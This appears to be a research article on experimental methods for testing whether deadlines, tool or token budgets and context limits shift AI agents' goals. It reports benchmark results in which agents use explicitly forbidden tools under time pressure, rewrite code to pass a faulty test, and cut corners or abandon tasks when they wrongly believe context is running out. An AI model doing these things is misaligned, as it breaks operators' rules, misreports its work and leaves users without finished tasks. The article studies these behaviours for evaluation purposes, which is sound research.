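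An agent that knows how much time is left may still misjudge what fits into it. In separate sessions, the three agents forecast how long each task would take. Most forecasts were too long, and the typical error was a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. Fable was the best forecaster, although it was the worst at keeping to a requested time. The earlier *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* found that GPT-5's median forecast was about six times the actual duration, and that GPT-4o reported "30 seconds" for agentic tasks that had run for ten minutes. With errors this large, the coding agent could easily skip tests that would have fit into its 20 minutes.

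### Clues that contradict the stated time

Transcripts contain many clues about time, such as durations in test reports, dates in file listings, and agents' own remarks like "this should take about ten minutes". Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found such clues in every transcript they examined, and many agents searched their own records for clock readings. Removing the clues made Sol much worse at estimating how long a finished run had taken, and raised the typical error to a factor of about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. With a tool that reported elapsed time, all three were almost exactly right.

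An agent told that seven hours and 40 minutes of an eight-hour session have passed may doubt it if the file dates are all three minutes apart. Such conflicts could mislead older models. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang and colleagues asked models which of two responses had taken longer to generate. Llama-3.1-8B was right 77% of the time when timestamps agreed with the length of the text, but only 48% when the longer response had the shorter recorded time. Adding token counts to the conflicting timestamps reduced its accuracy to 16%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was right 99% of the time in all three cases.

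A current agent would probably handle the conflict at least as well as QwQ-32B, but it might also realise that someone made up the deadline. The safest approach is to let the time actually pass. If that is impractical, the experimenter can run the episode on a simulated clock, as long as it matches every date, log and clock tool the agent can access.

*CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated workplace, uses a clock of this kind that adds 30 seconds for each turn. A run can last up to 200 turns, so thinking takes up at most 100 simulated minutes, whether the model is fast or slow. Counting actual generation time can change results a great deal. *CoworkerBench* cites Gaia2, another benchmark, where ignoring generation time raised one model's success rate on time-sensitive scenarios from 0% to 34.4%.

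### Choosing how to convey the limit

| Format | What the agent has to do | Main problem in a test of goals |
|---|---|---|
| One statement at the start | Remember the limit and estimate the time used | The perceived horizon can drift away from the true one |
| Countdown at every turn | Read the latest number | Repeated mentions of time may have an effect of their own |
| Clock tool | Decide to look | The agent may look late or never |
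| Turn count | Read or count the turns | One turn can hold a single command or a long stretch of work |
| Words of urgency | Hurry | The words ask for haste and give no horizon |

The best default is to show both groups a countdown. Just before the choice, one group could see "Time left: 20 minutes" and the other "Time left: 480 minutes". Both groups should get updates equally often, so that repeated mentions of time can't explain a difference between them. The experimenter should also state each group's limit at the start, so that the agent can plan around it.

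Turn counts are a useful second format, since the negotiating agents handled them so well. If an agent favours features over repairs both with 20 minutes left and with ten turns left, the result depends less on how it understands minutes. A clock tool is closer to the way many agents work in practice, and its call log records when the agent checked the time. But agents that choose to check may differ from those that don't, which makes the groups harder to compare.

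Messages that tell the agent how much time is left should avoid words of urgency. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to exam-style questions. Answers became 5.5% to 10.6% shorter on average, depending on the question set, and accuracy mostly stayed about the same or improved. The researchers point out that the models may simply associate "quick" with "brief". Similarly, an agent that omits a handoff note after such a message may be following what it takes as a request for brevity rather than acting on a belief about how much time is left.

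### Asking the agent in a copy of the episode

*Secondary benefits of manipulation checks* cites the psychologist Leon Festinger's 1953 warning that it is "rarely safe to assume beforehand" that a manipulation will succeed. The obvious check is to ask the agent how much time it has left. But according to *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, participants may wonder what such a question is about. Asking could therefore affect the agent's behavior, which is a reason to keep the question out of the main episode.

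Researchers can't copy a human participant, but they can copy an agent's episode. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did this with finished runs and asked the copies how long the work had taken. The same method works for remaining time during a run:

1. Save the full state of the episode, including the context, the files and any simulated clock, at several points: straight after the notice, midway, and just before the choice under study.
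2. Start a copy from each saved state with its tools switched off. With a clock tool available, the answer would show what the agent can find out, which may differ from what it believed.
3. Ask the copy, "How much time do you have left for this work?" Accept "no limit" and "I can't tell" as answers. Then ask how long each available option would take.
4. Discard the copy and let the original episode continue without the question.
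5. Compare the answer with the time that was actually left according to the stated limit.
6. Repeat the procedure with several limits, such as 5, 20, 80 and 320 minutes.

A few copies of each saved state are worth questioning, because a model's answers vary. The copies share one history, though, so ten copies of one episode are not ten independent episodes.

The last step matters because an agent can give the right answer by luck. In an early study for *AgentTime*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus looked well calibrated because its runs averaged 85 minutes, but GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so a similar forecast was about four times too long. Similarly, an agent that always says "about 20 minutes" would pass a check that used only a 20-minute limit. With several limits, the experimenter can calculate a slope, as *AgentTime* does, but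 for reported time against stated time. The slope should be close to 1, and it would be 0 for the agent that always gives the same answer.

Even a correct answer is limited evidence, because the question may lead the agent to work out something it would otherwise have ignored, and after a countdown it can just repeat the last number. The experimenter can also check behaviour by offering the agent, in separate episodes, a choice between a 30-minute job that is worthless unless finished and a less valuable job that takes five minutes. The prompt should state both durations so that a poor forecast can't affect the choice. An agent that has registered the limit should take the long job with eight hours left and the short one with 20 minutes left. If it reports "20 minutes" but still starts the long job, it isn't using the limit to choose.

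### When the check fails

Suppose the coding agent chooses repairs over features equally often at both horizons. If the copies report about 20 minutes in one group and about eight hours in the other, and the agent also passes the check on behaviour, the result is evidence that the horizon has little effect on that choice, within the precision that the number of episodes allows. If both groups report "no limit", the experiment has not tested whether the horizon matters. If the choices differ but the reported horizons do not, something else in the notice, such as a hint that the user is impatient, probably caused the difference.

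Experiments on people often leave it unclear whether participants registered the manipulation. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of research on moral judgment, covers 109 effect sizes, 51 of which came from studies that reported no manipulation check. The most common check compared response times across conditions. A similar check on agents, such as whether they write less near a deadline, would be weak, since a prompt that merely sounds hurried may also shorten their output.

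Dropping the episodes that fail the check and analysing the rest can bias the experiment, as Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) warn in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but the treatment can influence which episodes pass, so the remaining episodes may no longer be comparable across groups.

For example, suppose the horizon has no effect on the agent's choices. In half of all episodes, the agent reads its instructions carefully and chooses the repair 80% of the time. In the other half, it reads carelessly and chooses the repair 40% of the time. The 20-minute and eight-hour groups therefore both choose the repair in 60% of episodes. Now suppose that a careless agent assumes it has eight hours. Only the careful half of the 20-minute group passes the check, but everyone in the eight-hour group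 passes because the careless assumption happens to be right.

| | 20 minutes left | Eight hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the repair, all episodes | 60% | 60% |
| Passed the check | 50% | 100% |
| Chose the repair, after dropping failures | 80% | 60% |

Dropping the failures creates a 20-point difference where none exists. Asking the question in a copy doesn't prevent this, because the bias comes from selecting episodes by the answer. The main analysis should therefore compare all episodes in one group with all episodes in the other.

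Keeping the failures in the analysis dilutes a real effect. Suppose the notice changes the perceived horizon in only 40% of the 20-minute episodes and shifts choices by 20 points in those. The difference between the full groups is then 8 points, and detecting it takes about six times as many episodes as detecting a 20-point difference. Dividing 8 by 0.4 recovers the 20 points only if the notice affects choices solely through the perceived horizon, which is doubtful if it also makes the user sound impatient. It is better to compare formats in a pilot study, choose one that the agent registers in nearly every episode, and then run the main experiment on new episodes.

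## Testing deadlines and time budgets

An experimenter can vary a deadline by changing one number in the instructions. For the coding agent, every episode would have the same bug, files, tools and reasoning settings. The instructions would give a limit of 20 minutes in half of the episodes, chosen at random, and eight hours in the rest. In both groups, the harness would stop an episode only after ten hours. The two groups should run at the same time, because a provider may update its model from one week to the next.

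Each episode should offer the choice only once. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models the 27 choices between sooner and later payments described earlier. Telling the models that they were under pressure multiplied their discount rate by 2.8 in a fresh conversation, but by 12.6 when the same sentence followed a first set of answers. They conclude that a model takes a repeated question as a request to answer differently. An agent that chooses with eight hours left and again with 20 minutes left might therefore change its answer only because the choice was repeated.

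### Claude Opus 5.5 with four, eight and sixteen hours

Cole and colleagues came close to this design in their November 2026 experiments by doubling the time limit while keeping the task and tools the same. Scores use the same 100-point scale as before, where 0 is the value of the starting solution.

| Model and task | Limits compared | Runs | Average hours worked | Change in score with the longer limit (95% interval) |
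|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, aircraft design | 8 and 4 hours | 48 and 96 | 2.5 and about 1.2 | +14.3 (8.2 to 20.7) |
| Opus 5.5, storm-surge forecasting | 8 and 4 hours | 48 and 48 | 3.4 and 2.3 | +7.1 (3.6 to 10.5) |
| Opus 5.5, aircraft design | 16 and 8 hours | 48 and 48 | 8.9 and 2.5 | +10.8 (2.1 to 19.3) |
| GLM-5.3, aircraft design | 16 and 8 hours | 24 and 24 | 1.61 and 1.57 | None detected |

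The storm-surge comparison provides the strongest evidence because both groups ran at the same time. An outage stopped 49 runs in the first attempt, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment under a rule they had written before seeing any scores. The sixteen-hour aircraft runs are slightly weaker evidence because they were compared with eight-hour runs from three days earlier.

The enforced limit changed along with the stated one, but this matters little. No run reached its limit, so the enforced limit could only have affected an agent that detected it some other way. A bigger problem is that 10 of the 48 eight-hour aircraft runs and 8 of the 48 eight-hour storm-surge runs lasted more than four hours, so some of the higher scores may come from work that the four-hour limit would have cut off. Dropping those runs would bias the comparison, since they may have differed from the others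 from the start. It would be better to score every eight-hour run as it stood at four hours.

GLM-5.3 worked for about as long with sixteen hours as with eight. The interval for the ratio of working times (0.93 to 1.13) rules out an increase close to the one Opus showed on the same task, which was more than threefold. GLM-5.3's score also barely changed, but this is less informative because its designs were worse than the aircraft it started with. The starting aircraft earns 0.227 on the task's scale, while GLM-5.3's designs averaged 0.149 with sixteen hours and 0.153 with eight. Pacing itself differently would probably not have improved its score much. GLM-5.3 may also never have registered the time limit, which could have been checked by asking it about the limit in a copy of the episode.

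### How much of a limit different models use

Cole and colleagues also ran six models on all 26 tasks with time limits ranging from 1/128 of the usual limit (just under four minutes for an eight-hour task) to the full limit. Each model made four attempts per task at each shorter limit and eight at the full limit.

| Model | Share of limit used, at 1/128 | At 1/8 | At full limit | Runs cut off at 1/8 | Score at 1/8 | Score at full limit |
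|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 88% | 85% | 86% | 2% | 22.1 | 54.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60% | 70% | 75% | 0% | 14.4 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 106% | 100% | 95% | 27% | 27.6 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 106% | 100% | 95% | 18% | 26.6 | 41.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 103% | 86% | 74% | 9% | 5.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92% | 74% | 56% | 2% | 6.6 | 12.4 |

(Some figures exceed 100% because the harness checked the time only between turns.)

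The Claude models stop on their own after using a fairly steady share of their time limit, while the GPT models work until the limit. Astra scores higher than Fable 5.2 when time is short and lower at the full limit, so the deadline determines which model does better, even if neither model's goals change.

Opus almost never reaches its time limit, so an experimenter can state and enforce the same limit. Astra often reaches its limit, and the harness cut off 90% of its runs at the shortest one. For a model like Astra, the experimenter has to set the enforced limit well beyond the stated one, and the choice under study should come before the stated limit expires.

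The type of task matters too. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, Fable 5.1 adjusted to requested durations mainly on open-ended work. Every OWE-Bench task is open-ended, with no score at which the work counts as finished, so these tasks are good for studying pacing. Short jobs with a clear end, such as the one-minute repair and the one-minute feature, are better for studying goals because pacing has little room to affect the results.

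### Did Opus change its pace or its goals?

Most of Opus's aircraft runs with an eight-hour limit took less than four hours, so it could usually have done the same work with a four-hour limit. But with the shorter limit it worked about 1.3 hours less and scored 14 points lower, which lost time alone does not explain. If Opus always valued points the same relative to hours, and expected the same gain from more work, the extra 1.3 hours should have been equally worthwhile under both limits. Its behaviour therefore departs from the fixed-goal baseline.

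Opus's use of time suggests that it has a habit of planning around the limit. It used 32% of the eight-hour limit and 29% of the four-hour limit on aircraft design. On four other tasks, the shares under the full and halved limits were also within five percentage points of each other, although they ranged from about 70% on one task to over 90% on another. A goal shift is also possible, since Opus may have cared less about the quality of the design, or more about finishing early, when its limit was shorter. But this explanation is less simple, because the shift would have to produce nearly the same share under both limits on every task by coincidence.

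The shorter limit did not reduce Opus's testing either. Opus used all twelve test flights in all 144 of its four-hour and eight-hour aircraft runs, and it usually stopped 15 to 20 minutes after the last flight, even with hours left. In one run it explained that it had no flight tests remaining, "so more changes would be hard to validate".

On two other tasks, Cole and colleagues compared half-length runs at their end with full-length runs halfway through their limit. The half-length runs scored 0.010 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0.040 lower to 0.020 higher. They chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs repeating. Still, the result suggests pacing, because agents with the shorter limit seem to have done much the same work for less time.

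Opus may also have inferred from the limit how much effort the operator wanted. An experimenter could test this by telling both groups that only the final score matters and finishing early has no value. If the four-hour runs then became as long as most of the eight-hour ones, the original difference would have come from that inference.

However, a single score cannot show how an agent trades one outcome against another. Some OWE-Bench tasks would allow a better test because they combine several outcomes. In one, the agent must make a database load faster, take up less space and answer queries with less work. An experimenter could run this task with stated limits of eight and sixteen hours and compare how much each outcome had improved after the same amount of work. If Opus concentrated on query speed under the shorter limit and on storage under the longer one, its priorities might have changed,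 but the experimenter would first have to check that storage improvements don't simply take longer.

### A simulated company with 50 days instead of 500

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has agents run a simulated software company that starts with $1 million and no customers. The goal is to end with as much cash as possible, normally after 500 days. In one variation, the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days and told agents to maximise cash over that period. No model finished above its starting balance.

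A shorter simulation should change what a good manager does. Development and advertising cost money immediately, but the revenue may arrive weeks later, so a company that closes on day 50 should invest less in its product than one that closes on day 500. A cash balance does not show whether the agents made this adjustment. They could have lost money by making investments that would bring in revenue only after the simulation ended, or by carrying out a sensible strategy badly.

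The agents' low ability makes the second explanation hard to rule out. Even with 500 days, only 3 of 16 models finished any run with more than $1 million. A simple program with fixed prices and no language model finished with $15.8 million, more than any of the models. Some agents also failed too early for the change in horizon to matter much. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt after an average of 36 days in the 500-day version, so a 50-day limit would barely have shortened its runs.

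An experimenter could learn more by comparing how much agents spend on research in the first two weeks when they expect either 50 or 500 days, because both groups will have had the same time to act. Agents in the simulation already forecast their cash four weeks ahead each week, and these forecasts would supply some of the beliefs needed for a fixed-goal baseline. Before the comparison, the experimenter should also check that the agents can make money at the longer horizon.

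An agent can plan to spend less on customers near the end of a run without its goal having changed. On day 469 of one of the 500-day runs, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to forecast its last weeks, in which weekly spending on operations, including customer support, fell from $35,000 in week 68 to $14,000 in week 71. This need not mean that the agent had come to care less about its customers, because its goal was always cash on day 500, and customers leaving after that day would not reduce that cash.

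### Budgets of tool calls, tokens and seconds

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe several studies that give agents an explicit budget. BATS examines how agents plan and use tools when their tool calls are limited. BAGEN tests whether agents can estimate the resources they still need and whether they warn the user when a task is unlikely to fit the budget. Timely Machine gives models a few seconds or more of real time and rewards them for using all of it.

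These studies mainly concern how well agents use a budget, but their methods are also useful for testing goals. Replacing a time limit with a limit on tool calls changes how much of the budget each activity uses. An eight-minute test suite uses much of a 20-minute limit, but only one of 20 calls, the same as reading a file. If the coding agent skips the tests when it has 20 minutes but runs them when it has 20 calls, the time they take probably explains its choice. If it skips them in both cases, their duration is a less likely reason.

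A token budget has a different effect from a time limit, because reasoning uses tokens but waiting for a command to finish does not. In the shorter runs by Cole and colleagues, the GPT models typically spent 93% to 99% of their time generating text, compared with 32% to 73% for the Claude models, which spent much of the rest waiting for commands to finish. A time limit therefore works almost like a token limit for the GPT models. Experimenters comparing the two families should record tokens as well as minutes, since 20 minutes does not allow both the same amount of reasoning.

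The warnings studied in BAGEN would also be worth counting in a test of deadlines. Two agents may both skip the tests and submit the same code, but the user has a chance to extend the deadline only if the agent says early on that there is no time for tests.

A model trained with Timely Machine's reward to fill its budget may keep working out of habit, so the length of its runs would be weak evidence of how much it values the result.

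### Breaking rules when time is short

*PropensityBench* gives an agent a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one that the instructions explicitly forbid because of its harmful consequences. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault is in the system behind the tool. If the agent doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to twelve messages of increasing pressure and has up to twelve turns to respond to each.

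Under time pressure, the 12 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, used the forbidden tool in 46.4% of scenarios on average, ranging from 12.6% for OpenAI's o3 to 81.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Time pressure had about the same effect as the other five kinds of pressure, including financial losses and scarce resources, for which the averages were between 42.8% and 49.0%.

It is also hard to attribute the 46.4% to a deadline. The time messages move the deadline from more than six months away to less than an hour, but they also use more urgent wording, make the consequences of delay more severe, offer more resources and increase the frequency of monitoring. The senders also become more senior, from automated systems to executives. An agent might respond to any of these changes.

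The average failure rate was 18.6% before any pressure and 46.4% under pressure. This rise overstates the effect of pressure, because a scenario counts as a failure if the agent uses the forbidden tool even once, and the pressure messages give it many more opportunities to do so. An agent with an independent 18.6% chance of using the tool at each of the thirteen stages would use it at least once in 93% of scenarios. Real agents are more consistent across stages, but the calculation shows that repetition alone could produce a large rise.

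Repetition is a less convincing explanation for some models. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in 3.7% of scenarios without pressure, and in roughly another 27% after the first and mildest message, across all six kinds of pressure. A control group with neutral reminders in place of the pressure messages would show how much of this increase came from the pressure.

The broken safe tool makes these results even harder to interpret. An agent with six months left can wait for someone to repair the tool, while an agent with less than an hour may have to choose between breaking the rule and failing the task. An agent that always ranked the task above the rule would therefore break the rule only under the shorter deadline.

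*Agentic Pressure* (2026) deliberately creates a similar conflict. For example, an agent must arrange an urgent arrival but may not book air travel. The only feasible or efficient plan breaks the rule, and the correct response is to refuse. This tests whether an agent treats refusal as failure, but it doesn't show whether urgency makes the agent less willing to follow rules when it could follow them and still finish.

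Run length can also hide an effect of the deadline. In early tests reported in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, agents satisfied fewer constraints when their tasks took more steps. If the eight-hour episodes take more steps than the 20-minute ones, they may contain more rule-breaking for that reason. This is another reason to keep the number of turns before the choice the same.

Ozer and Nti provide evidence on what agents do when they have an honest alternative to cheating. They gave agents 20 small coding tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. No correct program could pass all five, but the instructions said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 episodes by changing its program to pass the faulty test, while two Claude models never cheated in 240 episodes.

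The researchers then told the agents that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, that they should leave such a test failing, and that they could report the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 new episodes. The guidance both settled which instruction mattered more and gave the agents an acceptable way to finish, so the experiment does not show which of these stopped the cheating. In 97% of the original cheating episodes, the agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning, so they were not just confused. But the cheating can't have reflected a fixed disregard for the specification, because the same models followed it once the instructions were clear.

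None of these coding episodes had a deadline. Ozer and Nti tested time pressure only by asking models what they would do in written dilemmas. Across all levels of pressure, models answering as themselves chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose it in 200 dilemmas, yet it cheated in most of its coding episodes. These answers therefore do not reliably predict how an agent would act near a real deadline.

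An agent facing a deadline may break a rule because it cares less about rules or because the honest route takes too long. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by varying how long the honest route takes. Suppose the coding agent can get its change approved by asking a reviewer, or can use an administrator's password that its instructions forbid it to use. The experimenter states in the prompt how long the review will take and that submitting late with an explanation is acceptable.

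| Honest route | With 20 minutes left | With eight hours left | What more rule-breaking at 20 minutes would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review takes 5 minutes | Fits | Fits | Less weight on the rule, or more weight on speed |
| Review takes 30 minutes | Does not fit | Fits | The agent may always have ranked punctuality above the rule |
| Review system is down | Blocked | Blocked for now | The agent may have been willing to wait only while it had time |

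Only the five-minute review directly tests for a goal shift. Suppose the agent uses the password in 2% of eight-hour episodes and 15% of 20-minute episodes. It had enough time to follow the rule in both, so a lack of time cannot explain the increase. The experimenter could then add an allowed shortcut that is as fast as the password. If the agent switches to this shortcut, it probably wanted speed and had not stopped caring about the rule.

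### Choosing the deadline

A deadline can seem close because few minutes remain or because most of the session has passed. The fixed-goal baseline depends on the minutes, but Opus seems to pace itself by the share of the limit. Three conditions can separate the two:

| Time left | Total limit | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 50% |
| 20 minutes | 480 minutes | 4% |
| 240 minutes | 480 minutes | 50% |

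Comparing the two 20-minute conditions tests whether the share of the budget left affects the agent's choice, and comparing the two 50% conditions does the same for the number of minutes left. If the agent chooses the repair with 20 of 40 minutes left but the feature with 20 of 480 left, the number of minutes left cannot explain the difference. The transcripts before the choice should match except for the clock. The limit should also appear as minutes left, because an agent can use "finish by 5 p.m." only if it knows the current time.

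The prompt should also make clear whose deadline it is. "This session ends in 20 minutes" limits the agent's time, but someone else may be able to finish the work tomorrow. "The customer needs the fix in 20 minutes" describes the customer's need, so an agent could reasonably submit a partial fix for the customer's sake. The first version is better for testing the agent's own priorities. The sender should be the same in every episode, and the prompt should state that nobody needs the result before tomorrow.

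The consequences of being late can change an agent's best choice even when the deadline stays the same. In OWE-Bench, the harness stops a late run and grades the work as it stands, so an agent that has already submitted something good loses little. *Late but Valuable* (2026) points out that in a laboratory, a reaction or cell culture cannot wait, so a late answer can waste a sample and instrument time.

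Suppose a correct bug fix is worth 10 points if it arrives on time. Without tests, the coding agent's fix is correct 70% of the time, so submitting it immediately is worth 7 points on average. Testing raises the chance of a correct fix to 95%, but the agent then has a 40% chance of missing the deadline. If a late fix is worth nothing, testing is worth 0.6 × 9.5 = 5.7 points, and the agent should skip it. If a late fix keeps half its value, testing is worth 5.7 + 0.4 × 4.75 = 7.6 points, and the agent should run the tests. If the experimenter doesn't state how much value a late fix loses, the agent has to guess, and the experimenter may mistake a difference in that guess for a difference in goals.

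## Testing context limits

An agent can also run short of tokens as its context window fills, and some models change how they work long before the window is full. The best-known case comes from Cognition, which rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

### What Cognition observed

Nolan (2025) describes Cognition's findings in the Fortune article *'I think you're testing me'*. As Sonnet 4.5 approached its context limit, it began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions in order to finish. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it thought it was running out of room, even if plenty remained. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, yet it was "very precise about these wrong estimates". Cognition nicknamed this behaviour "context anxiety", which is not a claim about the model's feelings.

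To stop the shortcuts, Cognition switched on a test version of the model with a one-million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens, and the shortcuts disappeared. With 180,000 tokens of history, the model would previously have had 20,000 left, but now it appeared to have 820,000.

Nolan's account is a developer's field report and doesn't include the number of runs, the rate of unfinished tasks or a controlled comparison. Cognition may have changed other parts of Devin at the same time, and the million-token version may have differed in more than its context window. The remedy is still the most informative part of the report, because it suggests that the behaviour depended more on the model's estimate of its remaining context than on the amount of text it had to process.

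It doesn't suggest a goal shift, since Sonnet 4.5 may simply have had the wrong perceived horizon.

### How a model learns how much room is left

Sonnet 4.5 has a feature that Anthropic calls context awareness. The platform inserts the size of the context window at the start of a conversation and an update after each tool call, for example that the model has used 35,000 of 1,000,000 tokens and 965,000 remain. This makes the wrong estimates puzzling, and Nolan's account does not explain them. Anyone repeating the test should record which counts reached the model.

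Few models have this feature. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and notes that Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms. For many newer models, developers can set a task budget, the advisory token allowance described earlier. They choose the total, which must be at least 20,000 tokens, and can also set how much of it remains. The budget doesn't have to match the context window, so a model can see a low count when almost all of its window is unused.

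Running out of tokens doesn't have to end the work either. Besides compaction, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes context editing, which deletes old tool results from the window, and a memory tool, which lets the model store files outside the window and read them in later conversations. How an agent should act near the limit depends on whether it knows about these features.

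### Whether newer models still do it

Anthropic's engineers saw the behaviour in Sonnet 4.5. Compaction was not enough to stop it, so they cleared the context window and started a fresh agent with a handoff note. They stopped doing these resets with Opus 4.5 because, according to Anthropic, that model "largely removed that behavior on its own".

The behaviour did not disappear entirely. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes rare cases, without giving rates, in which this 2026 model suggests starting a new session, offers to hand off its work or trims it when deep into a very long session. The most common trigger is a visible countdown of remaining tokens, and the guide recommends hiding the countdown or adding a reassurance that ample context remains. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, which covers the next version, still includes an instruction not to stop because the context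 or session is long. This is weak evidence that the problem continued, because the instruction is one sentence in a general prompt about finishing tasks.

In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four newer models a live indicator of context use, a tool for replacing parts of their history with a summary, and a warning near the limit. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly responded to the first warning by giving its final answer. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly summarised to make room and carried on.

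Opus 5.5 was near a real limit, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had stopped with ample room left. But Opus 5.5 could have made more room and rarely did. On the document research questions, it scored lower at small context limits than when the harness summarised its history automatically. It may have answered before it had enough evidence, although the researchers did not test this explanation directly.

When the models summarised depended heavily on an instruction to consider it only once 85% of the space was in use. Opus 5.5 almost never summarised under this instruction, but after it was removed, the model did so regularly, starting at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token limit, or about 20,000 tokens. Removing the instruction also lowered Kimi's median starting point at the same limit from about 84% to 29%. These large changes suggest that the timing reflects how the models interpret their instructions,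 or habits from training, more than settled priorities. Kimi's training, for instance, penalised overly long runs.

Models also differ enough that a result from one is a poor guide to another. *CTXAgent* (2026) gave seven models the same instruction to manage their own context, and two never called the compaction tool in six sessions.

### One name for several behaviours

Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" to mean summarising earlier than necessary, while Cognition used it to mean hurrying to finish. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) looked instead for statements in a model's reasoning that its answer would be too long to write out. They gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, in which each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. Among puzzles with the same number of disks, and after adjusting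 for differences between models, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained such a statement.

This correlation does not establish causation, because a model that has lost track of the solution may both complain about its length and get it wrong. The automatic detector flagged 21% of the reasoning records that human raters considered free of such statements and missed 20% of those that contained them.

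Some of the complaints were also correct. The paper reports that every puzzle fits within the models' output limits, but the 12-disk solution has 4,095 moves, and a Claude model needs about 25 tokens to write each one. The full solution would take roughly 102,000 tokens, and the two Claude models had a limit of 64,000, so it was sensible for them to stop early on those puzzles.

Igbinedion and colleagues also trained a small open model on successful solutions without such statements. On five-disk puzzles, which were absent from its training, the rate of detected statements fell from 28% to 12%. The model solved 25 of 30 puzzles, only two more than before, but a model trained on all successful solutions, including those with complaints about length, solved just 14. Training can evidently change this behaviour, which may be why it varies so much between model versions.

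None of these studies varied how many tokens a model believed it had left while holding the length of its context constant.

### What a fuller context does by itself

Models get worse at using their context as it grows, a decline known as context rot. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that the context length a model can use well is often much shorter than its official window. A coding agent that skips the tests after 300,000 tokens may be reacting to how few tokens it has left. It may also have overlooked an instruction to run them from 290,000 tokens earlier.

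In an ordinary run, every token the agent uses both lengthens the context and leaves less room before the limit, so comparing the agent's early and late choices in the same run cannot show which of the two influences them.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), models chose which goals to practise over 188 trials. When the researchers restricted the context to between 12 and 120 trials, most models became less accurate, but the goals they selected barely changed. This result doesn't transfer directly to long contexts, because the researchers shortened the context rather than adding irrelevant material to it.

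A long history can also be useful. In *No Reset* (2026), agents worked through sequences of coding tasks with a one-million-token window and kept their context from one task to the next. Opus 4.6 wrote half as many output tokens per task as when it started each task afresh, and DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 29% as many. An agent that already knows the code has less to look up, so a drop in output doesn't necessarily mean that it is hurrying.

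### Crossing stated tokens with actual length

An experimenter can separate these influences by varying the stated number of tokens left independently of the actual length of the context. Suppose the coding agent has a real window of one million tokens. Its context holds either 30,000 or 300,000 tokens of history, and a line from the harness shows either 15,000 or 600,000 tokens left. The agent then chooses between the repair and the feature. Each takes about 3,000 tokens, including reasoning, so either fits in all four conditions.

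| Condition | Actual history | Stated tokens left | Stated session limit | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, many left | 30,000 | 600,000 | 630,000 | 95% |
| Short, few left | 30,000 | 15,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Long, many left | 300,000 | 600,000 | 900,000 | 67% |
| Long, few left | 300,000 | 15,000 | 315,000 | 5% |

The instructions should state the session limit at the start, so that the later count of remaining tokens agrees with the amount of text the agent has processed. Otherwise, an agent that knows its context window holds a million tokens has good reason to doubt that only 15,000 are left after it has used 30,000.

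The next table gives invented results, as the percentage of episodes in which the agent chooses the repair.

| Short, many left | Short, few left | Long, many left | Long, few left | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 | The stated tokens left affect the choice |
| 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | The length or content of the history affects it |
| 80 | 70 | 70 | 60 | Both do, independently |
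| 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 | A low count matters only when the context is long |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | Neither has a detectable effect |

In an ordinary run, only the first and last conditions occur, because the context is short when many tokens remain and long when few do. Comparing those two conditions shows the same drop from 80% to 60% in each of the first four rows.

Only the first and third rows clearly suggest a goal shift. Both jobs fit within 15,000 tokens, so a lack of room would not explain why fewer agents choose the repair. As with a deadline, the agent may still have inferred that the operator now prefers features, so the prompt should rule that out.

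The fourth row is more ambiguous. The agent may ignore a low count unless the history is long, or it may react to the share of tokens left, which is 5% in the last condition but 33% with a short history. A short-history condition with the same 5% share would help separate these explanations, but it would leave too few tokens to complete either job. It is easier to raise the share in the long-history condition to 33%, by stating that 150,000 of 450,000 tokens are left. If the agent then chooses the repair 80% of the time, the length of the history alone cannot have caused the drop, though either the share or the number of tokens left might have.

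Estimating this kind of combined effect as precisely as either factor's average effect takes four times as many episodes. This is because, with equal numbers of episodes in each condition, the estimate of how much one factor changes the other's effect has twice the standard error of the estimate of either factor's average effect.

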